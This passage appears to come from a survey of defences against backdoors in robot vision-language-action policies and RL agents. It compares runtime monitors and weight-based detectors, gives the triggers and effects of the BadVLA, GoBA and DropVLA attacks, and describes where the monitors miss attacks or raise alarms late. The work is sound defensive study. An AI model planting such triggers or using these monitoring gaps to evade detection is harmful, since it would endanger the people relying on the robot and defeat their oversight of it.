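Many newer robots use vision-language-action policies, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and return a short series of movements. A user can give such a robot a task that is new to the monitor. Unfamiliar behaviour is then normal, so methods that flag it as suspicious become less reliable.

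*TMT* (2026) checks the network for two kinds of deviation. One part learns to reproduce the network's internal representation of clean inputs, and the other learns to predict how this representation normally changes from one layer to the next. A large error in either part means that the current input is unusual and can raise an alarm.

The table gives results for three attacks in simulated household tasks. For the unfamiliar tasks, the monitor trained on clean runs from three tasks and was tested on seven others. For the familiar ones, it trained on clean runs from all the tasks.

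| Attack | Trigger | Effect | Familiar tasks: caught / false alarms | Unfamiliar tasks: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch | The task fails | 100% / 1.6% | 100% / 0.6% |
| GoBA | A physical box | The robot pursues the attacker's goal | 95.4% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% |
| DropVLA | The word "carefully" and a red dot | The gripper opens | 100% / 1.3% | 73.6% / 0% |

GoBA is hard to detect because each movement, such as reaching for an object, could be part of a legitimate task. STRIP, a detector from image classification, generally rated GoBA runs as much more suspicious than clean ones, but caught only 4% of the GoBA runs at its chosen threshold. A threshold set on familiar tasks can therefore fail on new ones even when the score helps distinguish attacked runs from clean ones.

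On a real robot arm, after training on two tasks, the monitor caught every GoBA run in two others with no false alarms. RND, an older and simpler anomaly detector, did equally well. The published percentages are consistent with about 60 clean runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%.

*TMT* calls its simulated comparison post hoc, so the scores may overstate how well the method works. The second part of the method monitors only one pair of layers, chosen after the first part has caught a backdoored run on a familiar task. It therefore can't work until someone has used the trigger at least once. This matters for DropVLA on unfamiliar tasks, where the first part alone caught only 15.2% of runs.

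The paper also describes a repair that uses the policy's own actions as labels. A frozen copy of the policy acts on clean observations, and the user repeats its movements in a matching scene that contains the trigger. The policy is then trained to choose the same movements in both scenes. With the trigger present, task success rose from less than 1% to between 92% and 96%, while success on clean inputs fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. However, the user has to know the trigger well enough to reproduce it in a scene.

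### Inspecting an agent's weights in the TrojAI tests

Monitoring isn't the only way to avoid reconstruction. In the TrojAI competitions, the detectors judged agents before use. Reese and colleagues describe four environments, most of them with triggers that belong to the scene:

- a lava world in which the trigger rescales and shifts every number in the observation,
- a lava world with randomly placed squares, in which the trigger is the same cross that Vyas and colleagues used,
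- a memory task in which the trigger is a pattern of wall colours that the agent sees before it has to act,
- a simulated wheeled robot whose trigger is other moving objects flanking or following it.

One team calculated simple statistics of each network's weights, such as the largest value and the average in each layer, and used them to train a classifier on networks known to be clean or infected. On the two lava worlds, the classifier had ranking scores of 0.99 and 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. The method took 10 minutes for all the networks in the first world and 17 for those in the second. Vyas and colleagues also mention a method that measures how strongly each part of the observation affects the agent's estimate of an action's advantage, which did well on both worlds.

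For the last three environments, the detectors that met the organisers' accuracy threshold had average ranking scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.95. These averages leave out the weaker detectors, and Reese and colleagues list results by team, so they don't show which kind of method did best. Good averages can also hide errors that many detectors share, as in the memory task, where 12 of the 17 detectors misjudged the same network.

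Detecting a backdoor from weight statistics doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, but it requires a collection of similar networks already labeled as clean or backdoored. Vyas and colleagues consider this impractical for most users, who would have to train hundreds of agents to check one. The method is also weak on large networks, which would be a drawback for vision-language-action policies.

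### What the user gains and loses

The main advantage of monitoring over reconstruction is that it depends less on the trigger's form. Yu and colleagues tested defences against a patch that moves through the four corners of the screen over four steps. By their measure, BehaviorGuard recovered 98% of the lost performance, compared with 88% for SHINE and 74% for BIRD. But monitoring still relies on the assumptions that an active backdoor makes the agent's behaviour or inner activity unusual and that the recordings of clean play contain no triggers.

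Monitoring gives the user neither a picture of the trigger nor a repaired network. The backdoor stays in place, so the monitor has to run for as long as anyone uses the agent. An alarm also comes only after somebody has used the trigger. BehaviorGuard waits for five suspicious steps before it intervenes. With DropVLA on unfamiliar tasks, TMT's alarm came on average almost six decisions after the trigger appeared. By then, the robot may already have dropped what it was holding.

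A guard also keeps raising false alarms for as long as the agent runs, whereas a scan raises them only once. At the 8.6% rate for GoBA, a robot that performs 200 unfamiliar tasks a day would stop unnecessarily about 17 times.

The two approaches can also be combined. A correct alarm leaves the user with a recording from when the backdoor was active, which probably contains the trigger. SHINE starts from such recordings, and a user who can identify the trigger and reproduce it could use the repair from *TMT*.
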